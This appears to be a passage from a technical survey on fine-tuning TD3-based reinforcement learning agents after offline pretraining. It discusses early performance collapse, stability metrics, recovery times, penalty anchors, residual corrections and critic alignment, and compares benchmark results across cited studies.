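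Two other simple remedies are to tune the number of updates per online step and to let the pretrained policy collect some online data before training resumes. Neither reliably prevented an early collapse in the experiments of *ANCHOR* (2026), which also found that removing the offline data from replay can cause one.

### How final scores hide a collapse

When TD3 was fine-tuned on Walker2d medium with the offline data kept, the policy collapsed and then climbed back, but the starting and final scores of 80.9 and 82.1 do not show this. The spread between runs was 21.4 points for TD3 and 2.1 for TD3+BC, so some TD3 runs had probably not recovered when training stopped. Of the 16 TD3 results in the table, only Ant medium with an empty buffer ends below its starting score. Luo and colleagues plot the falls in learning curves but give no figures for their depth.

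The number of online steps also affects which algorithm scores higher. TD3+BC scores higher if the evaluation stops while TD3 is still recovering. If the evaluation continues until TD3 has overtaken TD3+BC, the final score doesn't show that TD3 collapsed. As Luo and colleagues point out, a benchmark with few online steps therefore favours stable algorithms, even if they improve slowly.

More recent TD3 results have the same limitation. Shin and colleagues report that plain TD3 fine-tuning reached final scores of 93.4 on HalfCheetah medium and 89.3 on Hopper medium over ten seeds, but these scores don't show what happened early in training. On Walker2d random, plain TD3 finished at 0.1, while Shin and colleagues' method reached 88.0. Plain TD3 clearly failed to learn there, but it may not have collapsed, because a policy pretrained on data from a random policy usually has little performance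 to lose.

### Stability and plasticity

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, introduced two measures that use the whole learning curve, as part of a study of 63 combinations of task, dataset and pretraining algorithm:

Stability = min(worst return − baseline, 0)

Plasticity = best return − worst return

The worst and best returns are taken over the whole of fine-tuning, including the pretrained policy before its first online update. Li and colleagues set the baseline to the pretrained policy's return or the average return in the offline dataset, whichever is higher. Stability is zero if performance never falls below the baseline, and negative otherwise. The best return then splits into three parts:

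best return = baseline + stability + plasticity

Here are two invented learning curves, in normalised scores, for a policy that starts at 50. Suppose the dataset averages 40, so the baseline is 50.

| Online steps | 0 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 | 22 | 15 | 38 | 55 | 72 | 70 |
| Agent B | 50 | 51 | 52 | 55 | 60 | 66 | 70 |

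Both agents finish at 70. Agent A's stability is 15 − 50 = −35 and its plasticity is 72 − 15 = 57, so its best score is 50 − 35 + 57 = 72. Agent B's stability is 0 and its plasticity is 20, so its best score is 70.

Plasticity can be misleading on its own. Agent A's is almost three times as high as agent B's, mainly because A's return fell so far. If it had dropped to 5 before reaching the same peak, A's plasticity would have been 67. The formula also doesn't account for order, so an agent that rose to 72 and then fell to 15 would have the same plasticity as A. Because plasticity here measures changes in return, a high value doesn't show that a network has kept its capacity to learn.

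Stability depends on the baseline. If the dataset's average were 80 instead of 40, agent B's stability would be −30, even though its performance never fell. A real example is a task in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, where Li and colleagues' dataset has an average score of 100 but a policy from ReBRAC, an extension of TD3+BC, starts at 45. The pretrained policy's own score is the better baseline for detecting a collapse.

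In the 32 settings where the pretrained policy was clearly better than its dataset, Li and colleagues measured an average stability of about −35 points over the first 50,000 steps of plain fine-tuning. The damage varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 34 points. The average combines agents fine-tuned with TD3 and with SAC, so it is not specific to TD3.

Over 500,000 steps, the average was −40, which suggests that most of the damage came early. But the two averages may not be strictly comparable. Where the policy and dataset performed about equally, stability improved from −8 to −4 over the longer period. This is impossible under the formula if the runs and baseline are the same, because the worst return can only stay the same or fall as more steps are included.

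### How long recovery takes

Neither measure records how long a fall lasts. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives recovery times for HiP3, which differs a good deal from TD3. HiP3 learns a model of the environment, keeps a pool of policies and selects one at each step. It updates the selected policy with SAC 15 times per online step, while Luo and colleagues made one update per step.

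The researchers tested HiP3 on two robots with two datasets each, in the original simulator and in a modified one with stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and different reward weights. Three seeds per setting gave 24 runs. They defined recovery as the first checkpoint after the drop at which the score had returned to its level before fine-tuning.

| Setting | Drop in points | Lowest score | Median steps to recovery (range) |
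|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random, original | 1.2 | 33.2 | 8,000 (7,000–9,000) |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, original | 1.4 | 46.6 | 11,000 (7,000–18,000) |
| Hopper random, original | 12.1 | 14.5 | 24,000 (15,000–31,000) |
| Hopper medium-replay, original | 16.7 | 43.0 | 18,000 (12,000–28,000) |
| HalfCheetah random, changed | 8.3 | 27.0 | 7,000 (6,000–10,000) |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, changed | 7.6 | 39.3 | 9,000 (7,000–12,000) |
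| Hopper random, changed | 14.6 | 11.2 | 26,000 (13,000–38,000) |
| Hopper medium-replay, changed | 20.4 | 27.7 | 17,000 (10,000–24,000) |

The median recovery time over all runs was 12,000 steps. Eighteen runs recovered within 20,000 steps, and every run recovered within 38,000. The median somewhat understates the recovery time after a real collapse, because it includes dips of little more than a point on HalfCheetah. Scores on Hopper fell further and typically took 17,000 to 26,000 steps to recover. The definition of recovery is also lenient, since a run counts as recovered even if its score falls again at the next checkpoint. TD3 might recover faster or more slowly, and Luo and colleagues' plots show only that its recovery rate varies between datasets.

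On a physical robot that acts 20 times a second, 12,000 steps take 10 minutes and 38,000 take about 32. These simulated recovery times apply only if the robot survives. When the simulated Hopper falls, the episode ends and the simulator puts it upright again, undamaged. If a real robot fell once every 200 steps, it would fall 60 times in 12,000 steps. Someone would have to pick it up each time, and a fall that broke a joint would end the recovery. Measuring the danger requires counting unsafe events separately from the return, because a robot that stands still and one that thrashes about can both get a low return.

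The HiP3 paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying aggressive updates. A fallback helps only if the operator notices the collapse in time. Li and colleagues evaluated their agents every 5,000 steps, which is fine in a simulator. On a robot running at 20 steps a second, that interval would leave a collapsing policy in control for up to about four minutes between checks.

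## Limiting how far the policy moves

Checking a robot more often shortens the time that a collapsing policy stays in control. Slowing the policy's movement acts on the collapse itself, because new data then have time to correct the critic before the actor has followed its errors very far. Most methods of this kind subtract a penalty from TD3's actor objective:

Q(s, π(s)) − β(π(s) − anchor)²

The anchor is an action the actor should stay near, and β sets the strength of the pull toward it. As with TD3+BC, the best action is the anchor plus a step along the critic's gradient, here ∇Q/(2β). The anchor can be the action recorded in the replay buffer, the action the pretrained policy would choose, or the action a slightly earlier version of the current policy would choose.

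The earlier torque example shows how much this choice matters. In that example, the critic's estimate is 1 + 0.5a, the true value is 1 − a², the recorded action is 0, and TD3+BC has pretrained the policy to choose 0.25. The table shows where the actor ends up if β = 1 and the critic never improves.

| Anchor | Actor maximises | Final action | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded action *a* | Q(s, π(s)) − β(π(s) − a)² | 0.25 | 0.94 |
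| Pretrained policy π₀ | Q(s, π(s)) − β(π(s) − π₀(s))² | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Recent policy π′ | Q(s, π(s)) − β(π(s) − π′(s))² | 1 | 0 |

With the recorded action as anchor, the policy stays where pretraining left it. The pretrained policy is a looser anchor at the same β, because the actor's distance is measured from 0.25 instead of 0. With a recent policy as anchor, the actor moves up by 0.25 each time the anchor catches up, and it eventually reaches the motor's limit just as plain TD3 does, so this anchor only gives the critic more time to learn. But if the critic were right and 1 were the best torque, only the recent policy would let the actor reach it.

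### Recorded actions

The simplest method is to keep the TD3+BC penalty during fine-tuning. Zhao, Boney and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, tested how strong it should be. They apply the weight α to the penalty, whereas Fujimoto and Gu apply it to the Q-value term, so their offline setting of 0.4 is equivalent to Fujimoto and Gu's default of 2.5. Keeping α at 0.4 online prevented sudden drops in performance but made learning very slow. Setting α to zero, which gives plain TD3, worked well after pretraining on Hopper's random dataset but caused an immediate collapse after pretraining on the medium and medium-expert datasets. Narrow datasets and near-expert policies needed a higher weight than broad datasets and weak policies, and no single value suited every task.

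Zhao and colleagues therefore let the agent's own returns set the weight:

1. TD3+BC pretrains an actor and ten critics for a million updates with α = 0.4.
2. The algorithm deletes a random 95% of the offline transitions, which leaves 50,000 out of a million.
3. The agent acts with exploration noise, while the algorithm trains on the mixed buffer with the current α.
4. The algorithm compares the latest return, R_cur, with a moving average, R_avg, and a target, R_tar, all as normalised scores divided by 100.
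5. It adds Δα to the weight and keeps the result between 0 and 0.4:

Δα = K_P(R_avg − R_tar) + K_D · max(0, R_avg − R_cur)

The first term lowers the weight while the agent is below its target, and lowers it faster the further below the agent is. The second raises the weight when an episode goes worse than usual. In a shorter conference version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues set K_P to 0.00003, K_D to 0.0001 and the target to 1.0. The longer version uses a target of 1.05. With the conference values, the weight rises whenever the latest return falls below the average by more than 0.3 times the distance from that average to the target. As the policy improves, a smaller drop is therefore enough to tighten the constraint. An agent averaging 0.5 tightens it after an episode below 0.35, while an agent averaging 0.9 does so after an episode below 0.87.

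Implementers should check how often the rule runs. The pseudocode in the longer version applies it once per episode, but the constants were probably tuned for applying it at every time step. At an average of 0.5, the first term is only −0.000015, so 250 full-length episodes would lower the weight by less than 0.004 if the rule runs once per episode. Applied at every time step, the same term takes the weight from 0.4 to zero in about 27,000 steps.

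The ten critics follow REDQ (randomized ensembled double Q-learning). Each critic target uses the lower estimate from a randomly chosen pair, and the actor maximises the average of all ten. In Zhao and colleagues' ablations, the ensemble stabilised training in most cases, but the method avoided collapse without it. Deleting offline data mattered more, as keeping all of it hurt performance even on medium-expert datasets. Keeping random transitions worked about as well as keeping the runs with the highest returns.

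Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned for 250,000 steps on 12 combinations of robot and dataset, with five runs each. Their method improved the pretrained policies without a dramatic early collapse, and it matched or beat the alternatives on every task. One alternative was balanced replay, which they rebuilt on TD3+BC instead of CQL. They point to the three medium-expert datasets, where balanced replay collapsed and their method did not. This supports Luo, Kay and colleagues' view that changing the sampling is not enough for TD3.

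The adaptive weight also did about as well as the best fixed weight found by searching on each dataset separately, and was slightly worse on only two of the 12. On four tasks with a simulated robot hand, pretrained on expert data, the same ensemble's performance collapsed immediately without the penalty, and the adaptive penalty prevented this. But the hand needed a starting weight 20 times larger (8 instead of 0.4), and Zhao and colleagues multiplied both constants by the same factor. Someone therefore still has to choose the range within which the rule adapts the weight.

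The rule also needs a target return. Where no expert score exists, Zhao and colleagues suggest using the largest possible reward per step times the episode length. This worked about as well as the expert score on Walker2d but was less stable on Hopper medium-expert, because a higher target makes the weight fall faster. A more basic limit is that the second term responds only after a bad episode. At the very start, the protection comes from the initial weight of 0.4.

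#### A fixed schedule

In *Improving TD3-BC*, Beeson and Montana avoid both the target return and the ensemble by lowering α on a fixed schedule. They start with an empty buffer, let the pretrained policy collect 5,000 transitions, and then train for 245,000 steps while the weight decays exponentially from 0.4 to 0.2:

α(n) = 0.4 × 0.5^(n/245,000)

Halfway through, the weight is about 0.28. The final weight of 0.2 corresponds to 5 in Fujimoto and Gu's convention. This is looser than the value of 4 at which their offline results began to worsen, but new data make it workable.

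Beeson and Montana also relax the penalty before the robot acts. After a million TD3+BC updates, they freeze the critics and train only the actor for another 250,000 updates. On most datasets, they cut the penalty to a fifth of its usual strength for this stage. They reason that critics trained under a strong constraint may become accurate enough to guide the actor a little further from the data. Freezing the critics keeps the actor's new actions out of the critics' targets, so overestimates cannot spread.

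The table gives normalised scores over five seeds. The last column starts from the ordinary pretrained policy, without the extra offline step.

| Dataset | TD3+BC | After offline refinement | After online fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 48.5 | 55.3 | 74.5 |
| Hopper medium | 56.6 | 100.1 | 93.7 |
| Walker2d medium | 83.3 | 89.1 | 105.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 44.5 | 48.7 | 68.0 |
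| Hopper medium-replay | 55.2 | 100.5 | 102.8 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 82.5 | 87.9 | 106.6 |

On Hopper, refinement on recorded data improved the policy about as much as 250,000 steps of acting, with no risk to a robot, but on HalfCheetah and Walker2d most of the gain needed online data. In the frozen-critic experiment of Luo, Xie and colleagues, a fixed critic ruined a good policy. However, they had retrained the critic and their actor had no penalty, whereas Beeson and Montana's actor still had a fifth of the penalty. Beeson and Montana found the refinement sensitive to how much they relaxed the penalty, especially on medium-expert data, and left it at full strength on three datasets.

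Fine-tuning was fairly stable, with few severe drops in performance. The exception was Hopper medium-expert, which took nearly the whole run to settle despite its high final score of 110.8. Beeson and Montana acknowledge that any drop may be unacceptable in high-risk settings. They tested only tasks that give a reward at every step.

#### A penalty on the critic as well

Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced ReBRAC, an extension of TD3+BC with two penalties. The actor maximises Q(s, π(s)) − β₁(π(s) − a)², much as before. The critic's target becomes

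y = r + γ[Q′(s′, a′) − β₂(a′ − â′)²]

where a′ is the policy's action in the next state and â′ is the action recorded there. Each transition must therefore include the next recorded action, which an ordinary TD3 buffer leaves out.

The critic's penalty lowers the value of reaching a state where the policy would depart from the data. In the two-step version of the torque example, the inflated target of 1.49 for turning right exceeded the reward of 1.2 for turning left. With β₂ = 0.5, the target drops to 0.99 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 0.99, and the robot correctly turns left. A penalty on the actor alone would limit the torque but would not correct any inflation that remained in the target.

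ReBRAC scored higher offline than a TD3+BC that Tarasov and colleagues had also tuned carefully, averaging 81.2 against 70.3 over 18 locomotion datasets and 76.8 against 28.7 in AntMaze. The gain can't all be credited to the second penalty, because ReBRAC also has deeper networks, layer normalisation in the critics (which rescales the signals inside the network), larger batches on the locomotion tasks and a discount factor of 0.999 in AntMaze. Tarasov and colleagues also report that ReBRAC had the best offline-to-online results among methods without ensembles, although they didn't design it for fine-tuning. They dropped TD3+BC's state rescaling partly because they wanted to run the algorithm online.

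### A recent policy

TD3-C (conservative TD3), the remedy that Luo and colleagues propose, keeps the actor near TD3's slowly changing target policy π′. It limits the average squared distance between the two instead of charging a fixed price for it:

maximise the average of Q(s, π(s)), subject to the average of (π(s) − π′(s))² ≤ ε

with ε = 0.00001. The standard way to train a network under such a limit is to add a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, a weight that adjusts itself during training. Writing d² for the average squared distance, the combined objective is

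Q + λ(ε − d²)

The actor is updated to maximise this expression, and λ is updated to minimise it. If the actor has moved too far, ε − d² is negative, so minimising the expression raises λ and strengthens the penalty on distance. If the actor is within the limit, ε − d² is positive and λ shrinks towards zero, which leaves plain TD3.

The equation in Luo and colleagues' paper has a minus sign before λ, which is almost certainly a misprint because the text describes a penalty on large policy updates. As printed, the equation would increase λ while the actor is within the limit, giving it a growing reward for moving away, and would reduce λ to zero when the actor is beyond the limit. Anyone coding from it would get an algorithm that encourages collapse.

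The limit is tight, allowing the current and target policies to differ by only about 0.003 for a single joint, on a scale from −1 to 1. The target policy closes 0.5% of this gap at each actor update, so if the limit held exactly and every update pushed the same way, an action could shift by roughly 0.008 in the first 1,000 steps and by 1.6 over all 200,000. These figures are rough because the limit applies to an average over states and λ enforces it only approximately. As intended, though, the policy can hardly move before new data arrive but can eventually go almost anywhere.

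The table shows TD3-C's normalised scores on the eight datasets from the previous section, averaged over ten seeds. The last two columns compare final scores when all three algorithms start with an empty buffer.

| Dataset | Offline data kept | Empty buffer | Minus TD3 | Minus TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 46.9 → 65.9 | 46.9 → 75.9 | −6.5 | +13.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 43.8 → 66.0 | 43.7 → 73.5 | −7.5 | +11.2 |
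| Hopper medium | 56.5 → 87.3 | 56.4 → 90.6 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 49.2 → 96.2 | 45.7 → 102.4 | +7.9 | −0.4 |
| Walker2d medium | 79.3 → 79.0 | 80.4 → 97.5 | +12.4 | +0.1 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 74.8 → 97.2 | 75.2 → 105.4 | +6.4 | +1.2 |
| Ant medium | 112.4 → 123.1 | 114.2 → 119.3 | +14.6 | −13.7 |
| Ant medium-replay | 85.7 → 121.7 | 82.2 → 125.5 | +2.6 | −6.8 |

TD3-C helps most clearly on Ant medium with an empty buffer, where its score rose from 114.2 to 119.3 while TD3's fell from 112.3 to 104.7. The constraint is a disadvantage on HalfCheetah, where TD3 can safely change its policy faster and benefits from doing so. In Luo and colleagues' learning curves, TD3-C also trains more steadily than TD3, most clearly when the buffer starts empty.

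With the offline data loaded into the buffer, TD3-C still collapsed on Ant medium, even though it finished with a score of 123.1. As with plain TD3, batches of mostly old data leave the critics' overestimates uncorrected at first. The limit slows the actor, but the critics still push it in the same direction, so the policy reaches the same bad actions if the correction comes too late.

Part of TD3-C's stability may also come from a limit on the size of the gradient that passes from the critic to the actor. Luo and colleagues list this limit among TD3-C's settings but not among TD3's. If they ran plain TD3 without it, the comparison cannot separate its effect from the effect of limiting how far the policy moves.

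TD3+BC with an empty buffer did about as well as TD3-C on average, and much better on Ant medium, where it reached 133.0. When the buffer starts empty, the recorded actions are the agent's own and their exploration noise averages to zero, so TD3+BC in effect penalizes distance from the agent's earlier policies. TD3-C similarly penalizes distance from the target policy, which trails the actor by a few hundred steps. Once TD3+BC's buffer has grown to 200,000 steps, its transitions are 100,000 steps old on average. Staying close to older policies holds the actor back for longer, which would fit TD3+BC's slower progress on HalfCheetah.

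### The pretrained policy

A copy of the pretrained policy can supply an anchor action in any state, including states missing from the log. It doesn't need the recorded data, so a team can still use it if storage, privacy or licensing rules force them to discard the dataset. *Freeze, Don't Clone* compares keeping such a copy fixed with continuing to train it by imitation on the agent's new data.

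The experiments use flow policies, which turn random noise into an action through a learned series of small steps. Unlike policies that output a single action or spread their actions around a single average, a flow policy can represent several quite different good actions in the same state, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

Two of the algorithms tested use the flow policy in different ways. IFQL (implicit flow Q-learning) samples 32 or 64 candidate actions from it and executes the one the critic rates highest. FQL (flow Q-learning) trains a separate actor μ to maximise

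Q(s, μ(s, z)) − α(μ(s, z) − F(s, z))²

where *z* is the random noise and F is the flow policy. This is the penalty from the table at the start of the section, with F as the anchor. If F stays frozen, the anchor is the pretrained behaviour. If F keeps imitating the agent's recent actions, the anchor moves with the agent.

The main comparison covered 35 simulated tasks, with a million offline updates, a million online steps and no offline data during fine-tuning. Freezing the flow policy worked better overall than continuing to train it by imitation. On a task in which an arm arranges two cubes, FQL succeeded in 97.7% of episodes with a frozen flow policy and in none with continued imitation. On a task in which a four-legged robot dribbles a ball, the rates were 30.3% and zero. Freezing alone was not enough on these two tasks, since success fell to zero on both without the penalty that connects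 the actor to the flow policy.

Further tests suggest how the damage happens. With continued imitation, the flow policy's error on held-out offline actions rose sharply within the first 100,000 online steps, and its actions became less varied. The agent then visited a narrower range of states, and the critic became worse at distinguishing state-action pairs in good runs from those in bad runs. Varying the imitation weight from a tenth to ten times its default did not prevent the collapse. Filling the buffer with 25,000 transitions from the pretrained policy before training prevented it, but freezing still gave better final results.

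Freezing the pretrained policy limits performance if that policy never proposes the action the task requires. However, IFQL improved on its starting performance even after pretraining on deliberately poor data, because the frozen policy still proposed a wide range of actions and the critic learned to choose among them. *Freeze, Don't Clone* acknowledges that the frozen policy may need to adapt if the environment changes greatly.

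#### Why TD3+BC improved on its own data

Luo and colleagues found nearly the reverse. TD3+BC stayed stable and learned faster once the offline data were removed. The type of policy partly explains the difference. TD3's actor chooses one action per state, so it has no variety of actions to lose, and imitating its recent behaviour only slows it down. IFQL needs varied candidate actions for its critic to choose from, and these become more alike when its flow policy imitates only the actions the critic selected.

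But a ReBRAC experiment in *Freeze, Don't Clone* does not fit this explanation. ReBRAC's policy has no such variety to lose either, and without offline data it collapsed whether or not imitation continued. The collapse without imitation resembles plain TD3's, but the collapse with imitation is harder to reconcile with TD3+BC's stability.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Luo and colleagues used running robots that earn a reward at every step, so a policy that gets slightly worse still learns which changes made it worse. The ReBRAC runs used manipulation tasks, where the reward changes only when the agent completes a subtask, so a policy that stops completing subtasks gets almost no information about how to recover. The algorithms also differ, since ReBRAC can penalise the critic too. The two studies have no task in common, so they don't show which difference matters most.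 The evidence so far for using TD3+BC on an empty buffer comes from tasks with frequent rewards.

### Bounded corrections to a frozen policy

A penalty discourages large changes but does not rule them out, because a steep enough error in the critic can outweigh any fixed β. Many recent robot studies use a stricter design. They freeze the pretrained policy and train a second network to add a small correction, called a residual:

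a = π₀(s) + δ(s)

A hard limit on the size of δ bounds how far critic errors can push the action from the pretrained one. In the torque example, with a pretrained action of 0.25 and a limit of 0.1, the worst torque the actor can choose is 0.35, which has a true value of 0.88. Plain TD3 ends at a true value of 0. The limit also keeps the actor from reaching the best torque, which is 0, because it can only get down to 0.15. Small changes to actions can still be unsafe, since their effects can add up over many steps.

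A residual network can also start with an output of zero, so the robot begins fine-tuning with exactly its pretrained behaviour, apart from exploration noise. The objective for the whole policy does not change suddenly.

*Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to a wheeled humanoid with 29 joints and two five-fingered hands. The base policy is trained by behaviour cloning on human demonstrations and outputs several actions at a time. The residual network takes the robot's observations and the base action as input and outputs a correction at every step, while the critic evaluates the sum of the base action and the correction. The learning algorithm uses TD3's delayed actor updates, smoothed target actions and slow target networks, and adds an ensemble of critics with layer normalisation. Before training starts,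 the robot collects data with the base policy plus random noise, and half of every training batch comes from the demonstrations.

Ankile and colleagues trained the humanoid entirely in the real world, using only a success-or-failure reward, on tasks such as passing a package between its hands. To their knowledge, this was the first successful real-world reinforcement learning on a humanoid with dexterous hands. They chose residuals partly because controlling the size of the correction makes exploration safer. But the base policy was trained only by imitation, not with TD3+BC, so the results do not show how the method handles a critic with errors from offline pretraining.

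Studies from autumn 2026 use TD3 more directly and limit the residual in several ways:

- *Res-HIL* (2026) uses TD3 to train a residual on a frozen imitation policy for dexterous manipulation from camera images, with human guidance during learning.
- *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) sets separate bounds for the arm and the hand, 0.002 per frame for the arm's increments and 0.10 for the hand in a compressed representation of its joints. A mask also restricts which parts of the robot the residual may change in each task.
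- *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) takes its limits from human corrections. The residual acts only at moments like those just before a person stepped in, and only in the few directions in which people usually corrected the robot. Two or three directions captured at least 96% of the squared size of the human corrections in all three tasks.
- *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026) combines a residual with TD3+BC and trains a separate one for each difficult part of a task. The actor imitates corrections from successful episodes, and an optional penalty pulls it back to the base policy in situations from failed ones.

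*When, Where, and What to Correct* also addresses what to store in the replay buffer when safety limits change a command before it reaches the motors. The buffer should contain the action the robot performed, because otherwise TD3's critic credits the result to an action the robot never took.

In the same study, the behavior of the gate, which switches the residual on, depended on the states used to train it. When trained on states in which a person was already correcting the robot, the gate never switched on in ten runs of the base policy. When trained on the states just before people intervened, it switched on in all ten. A robot acting alone may never reach the states a person would have steered it into, so the correction needs to start earlier.

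### The objection that constraints block exploration

McInroe, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Planning to Go Out-of-Distribution in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these constraints can be a mistake. If the behaviour policy was poor, staying near it keeps the agent near poor behaviour, and the online training period is too short to use on collecting data that resemble the log. They drop the constraints and ask which new data would help the agent most.

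McInroe and colleagues' method, PTGOOD, looks for state-action pairs that the offline data lack. It learns a model of the environment and a measure of how unusual each pair is compared with the dataset. At each step it samples several actions from the current policy, adds a little noise, and uses the model to predict the resulting states. It repeats this for several steps ahead to build a tree of possible futures, then executes the first action of the branch with the most unusual pairs. PTGOOD leaves the rewards unchanged; McInroe and colleagues had found that large exploration bonuses made agents lose what they had learned in pretraining.

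After 50,000 online steps, PTGOOD had the highest average return on all seven combinations of robot and dataset, and its lead was statistically significant on five. On Hopper random, it reached 3,246, compared with 1,576 for the same agent without planned exploration and 511 for PROTO, a method based partly on TD3 that limits each policy update.

These results are good evidence for planned exploration but weaker evidence against constraints. McInroe and colleagues chose tasks on which offline training could not produce an optimal policy, and all seven datasets were random or medium-replay. Policies pretrained on such data have a lot of room to improve and often perform too poorly to get much worse. Part of the gap may also come from the learned environment model that PTGOOD and its unconstrained baselines use with SAC, since the constrained methods have no such model. On HalfCheetah random,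 PROTO scored 7,877, slightly above the 7,434 scored by the unconstrained agent without planned exploration.

*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) reports that learning usually collapsed once a residual pushed the robot too far outside the demonstration data. The researchers therefore froze the base policy, scaled down the residual and penalised departures from the data. They accept that this may limit final performance but consider stability more important, especially on real robots.

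In Zhao and colleagues' Hopper runs, removing the penalty worked well after pretraining on random data but made performance collapse immediately after pretraining on medium and medium-expert data. This suggests that a constraint is most useful when the pretrained policy is already good and the data are narrow, which is also when a team is most likely to let the policy control a real machine.

Even PTGOOD explores only near the current policy, at a distance set by the planning noise. When McInroe and colleagues raised that noise too far, returns fell substantially.

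## Keeping, correcting or replacing the pretrained critic

Limiting how far the actor moves restricts the effect of the critic's errors but does not remove them. Other methods address the critic directly. After a million updates on recorded data, the critic holds a lot of information about the task. But it learned the value of the pretrained policy, which fine-tuning is meant to change, and if it was pretrained with an algorithm such as CQL, it also learned with a different update rule from TD3's. A team can keep this critic, correct it, add a second one or train a new one from random weights.

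### The arguments on each side

Keeping the pretrained critic saves a robot from having to learn values again online, which is slow when a task gives a reward only at the goal. The critic has to carry that reward back to earlier states through many rounds of bootstrapping, and meanwhile the robot would act with almost no guidance. The pretrained critic also suits the start of online training, at least after TD3+BC, because its targets use the next action of the pretrained policy, which is the policy about to act. A critic with random weights would push the actor in random directions from its first update.

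A team that discards the pretrained critic can train a new one on the recorded data, if it still has them. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) usually gave a new critic 10,000 updates, which took only about 30 seconds on one data-centre GPU. They argue that long training on the recorded data gives the old critic a systematic bias that a new critic would not have. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, add that fine-tuning ends with a different value function from the one that pretraining produces, so the critic has to learn it online in any case.

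That last premise is true but is a weak reason to discard the critic. Every TD3 critic estimates the value of a policy that keeps changing, and starting near the target still reduces the training needed. The inherited bias is a better reason, but an incomplete one, because a new critic trained on the same log has no more information about actions missing from that log.

Two comparisons with agents trained entirely from scratch also leave the critic's contribution unclear, because both replace the actor as well. In one case reported by Shin and colleagues, TD3 with random initial weights and the recorded data in its buffer did better from the start of online training than an agent pretrained with TD3+BC. Luo, Kay and colleagues, by contrast, found that pretrained agents did better.

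### Aligning the critic with the actor

Yu and Zhang (2023), in *Actor-Critic Alignment for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, process the pretrained critic once, at the switch, so that it agrees with the pretrained policy. Their method leads to SAC, where agreement has an exact meaning. SAC's optimal policy satisfies

Q(s, a) = V(s) + α log π(a|s)

where V(s) is the value of the state and α here sets how much randomness SAC rewards. If the policy makes one action more probable than another, the critic should therefore rate it higher, by an amount that the formula gives. TD3's policy assigns no probabilities, so the formula has no direct equivalent.

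Luo, Xie and colleagues built a version for TD3, called O2TD3, which has three steps.

1. **Re-evaluation.** The algorithm freezes the actor and trains a critic on the recorded data with TD3's ordinary targets. This removes the pessimism of a critic from CQL, and it supplies a critic when the pretrained policy came without one. After TD3+BC the step is unnecessary, since that critic already learned from these targets.
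2. **Alignment.** Still without acting, the algorithm lowers the critic's estimates for actions that it rates above the pretrained policy's choice.
3. **Constrained fine-tuning.** The agent acts, and a penalty keeps the actor near the best policy found so far.

Luo, Xie and colleagues show that, with enough updates, the error remaining after re-evaluation is at most √(Cε)/(1 − γ). Here ε measures how well the network can fit its targets, and C is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state-action pair and how often the log contains it. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies √(Cε) by 100. The bound covers only actions the policy already takes, not the neighbouring actions that the next actor update will try.

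Alignment deals with the neighbours. The pretrained action π₀(s) serves as an anchor, and its estimate stays where it was. For other actions, the algorithm sets a ceiling:

Q(s, π₀(s)) / (1 + d²)

where d² is the squared distance from the anchor, averaged over the joints. Estimates below the ceiling stay unchanged, and training pulls higher ones down to it. At the anchor the ceiling has zero slope, so a critic that follows it gives TD3 no reason to move the actor. The actor keeps training during this step, which leads it to overestimated actions that the alignment then lowers. The search uses recorded states only, so the robot doesn't have to try any of these actions.

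The printed formula replaces d² with the larger of d² and σ², where σ is the size of TD3's target noise, but the text describes an upper limit on distance, which would require the smaller of the two. With the usual σ of 0.2, the intended ceiling never drops below 96% of the anchor's value. The formula also works only for positive values. If the anchor's value is −10, dividing by 1.04 gives −9.6, and the ceiling would let other actions rank above the one it is meant to protect.

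In the torque example, the critic's estimate for the pretrained action, 0.25, is 1.125. Alignment lowers its estimate at the motor's limit from 1.5 to 1.08, which is below the estimate for the pretrained action, so the actor stays at 0.25. The critic is still badly wrong about the limit, where the true value is zero, and it doesn't move the actor towards the best torque, 0. Alignment protects what the pretrained policy can already do, but improvement has to come from the online data.

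Constrained fine-tuning then uses a penalty with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier, as TD3-C does, and also subtracts the penalty from the critic's targets, as ReBRAC does. The reference policy is the one that scored best in evaluations run every 1,000 steps. These are easy to run in a simulator, but a physical robot would have to perform each test episode. Replacing the reference at fixed intervals made evaluations unnecessary and gave competitive results, although narrow datasets needed intervals of 10,000 steps.

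The table shows normalised scores for O2TD3, starting from TD3+BC. The online scores are averages over five seeds.

| Dataset | Pretrained | After alignment | After 100,000 online steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 48.1 | 48.5 | 65.6 |
| Hopper medium | 56.3 | 61.4 | 100.3 |
| Walker2d medium | 83.1 | 84.2 | 96.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 44.3 | 45.2 | 58.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 59.3 | 50.0 | 101.3 |
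| Walker2d medium-replay | 77.2 | 75.9 | 100.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 92.0 | 78.6 | 97.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 101.6 | 106.4 | 112.5 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 110.5 | 110.5 | 113.0 |

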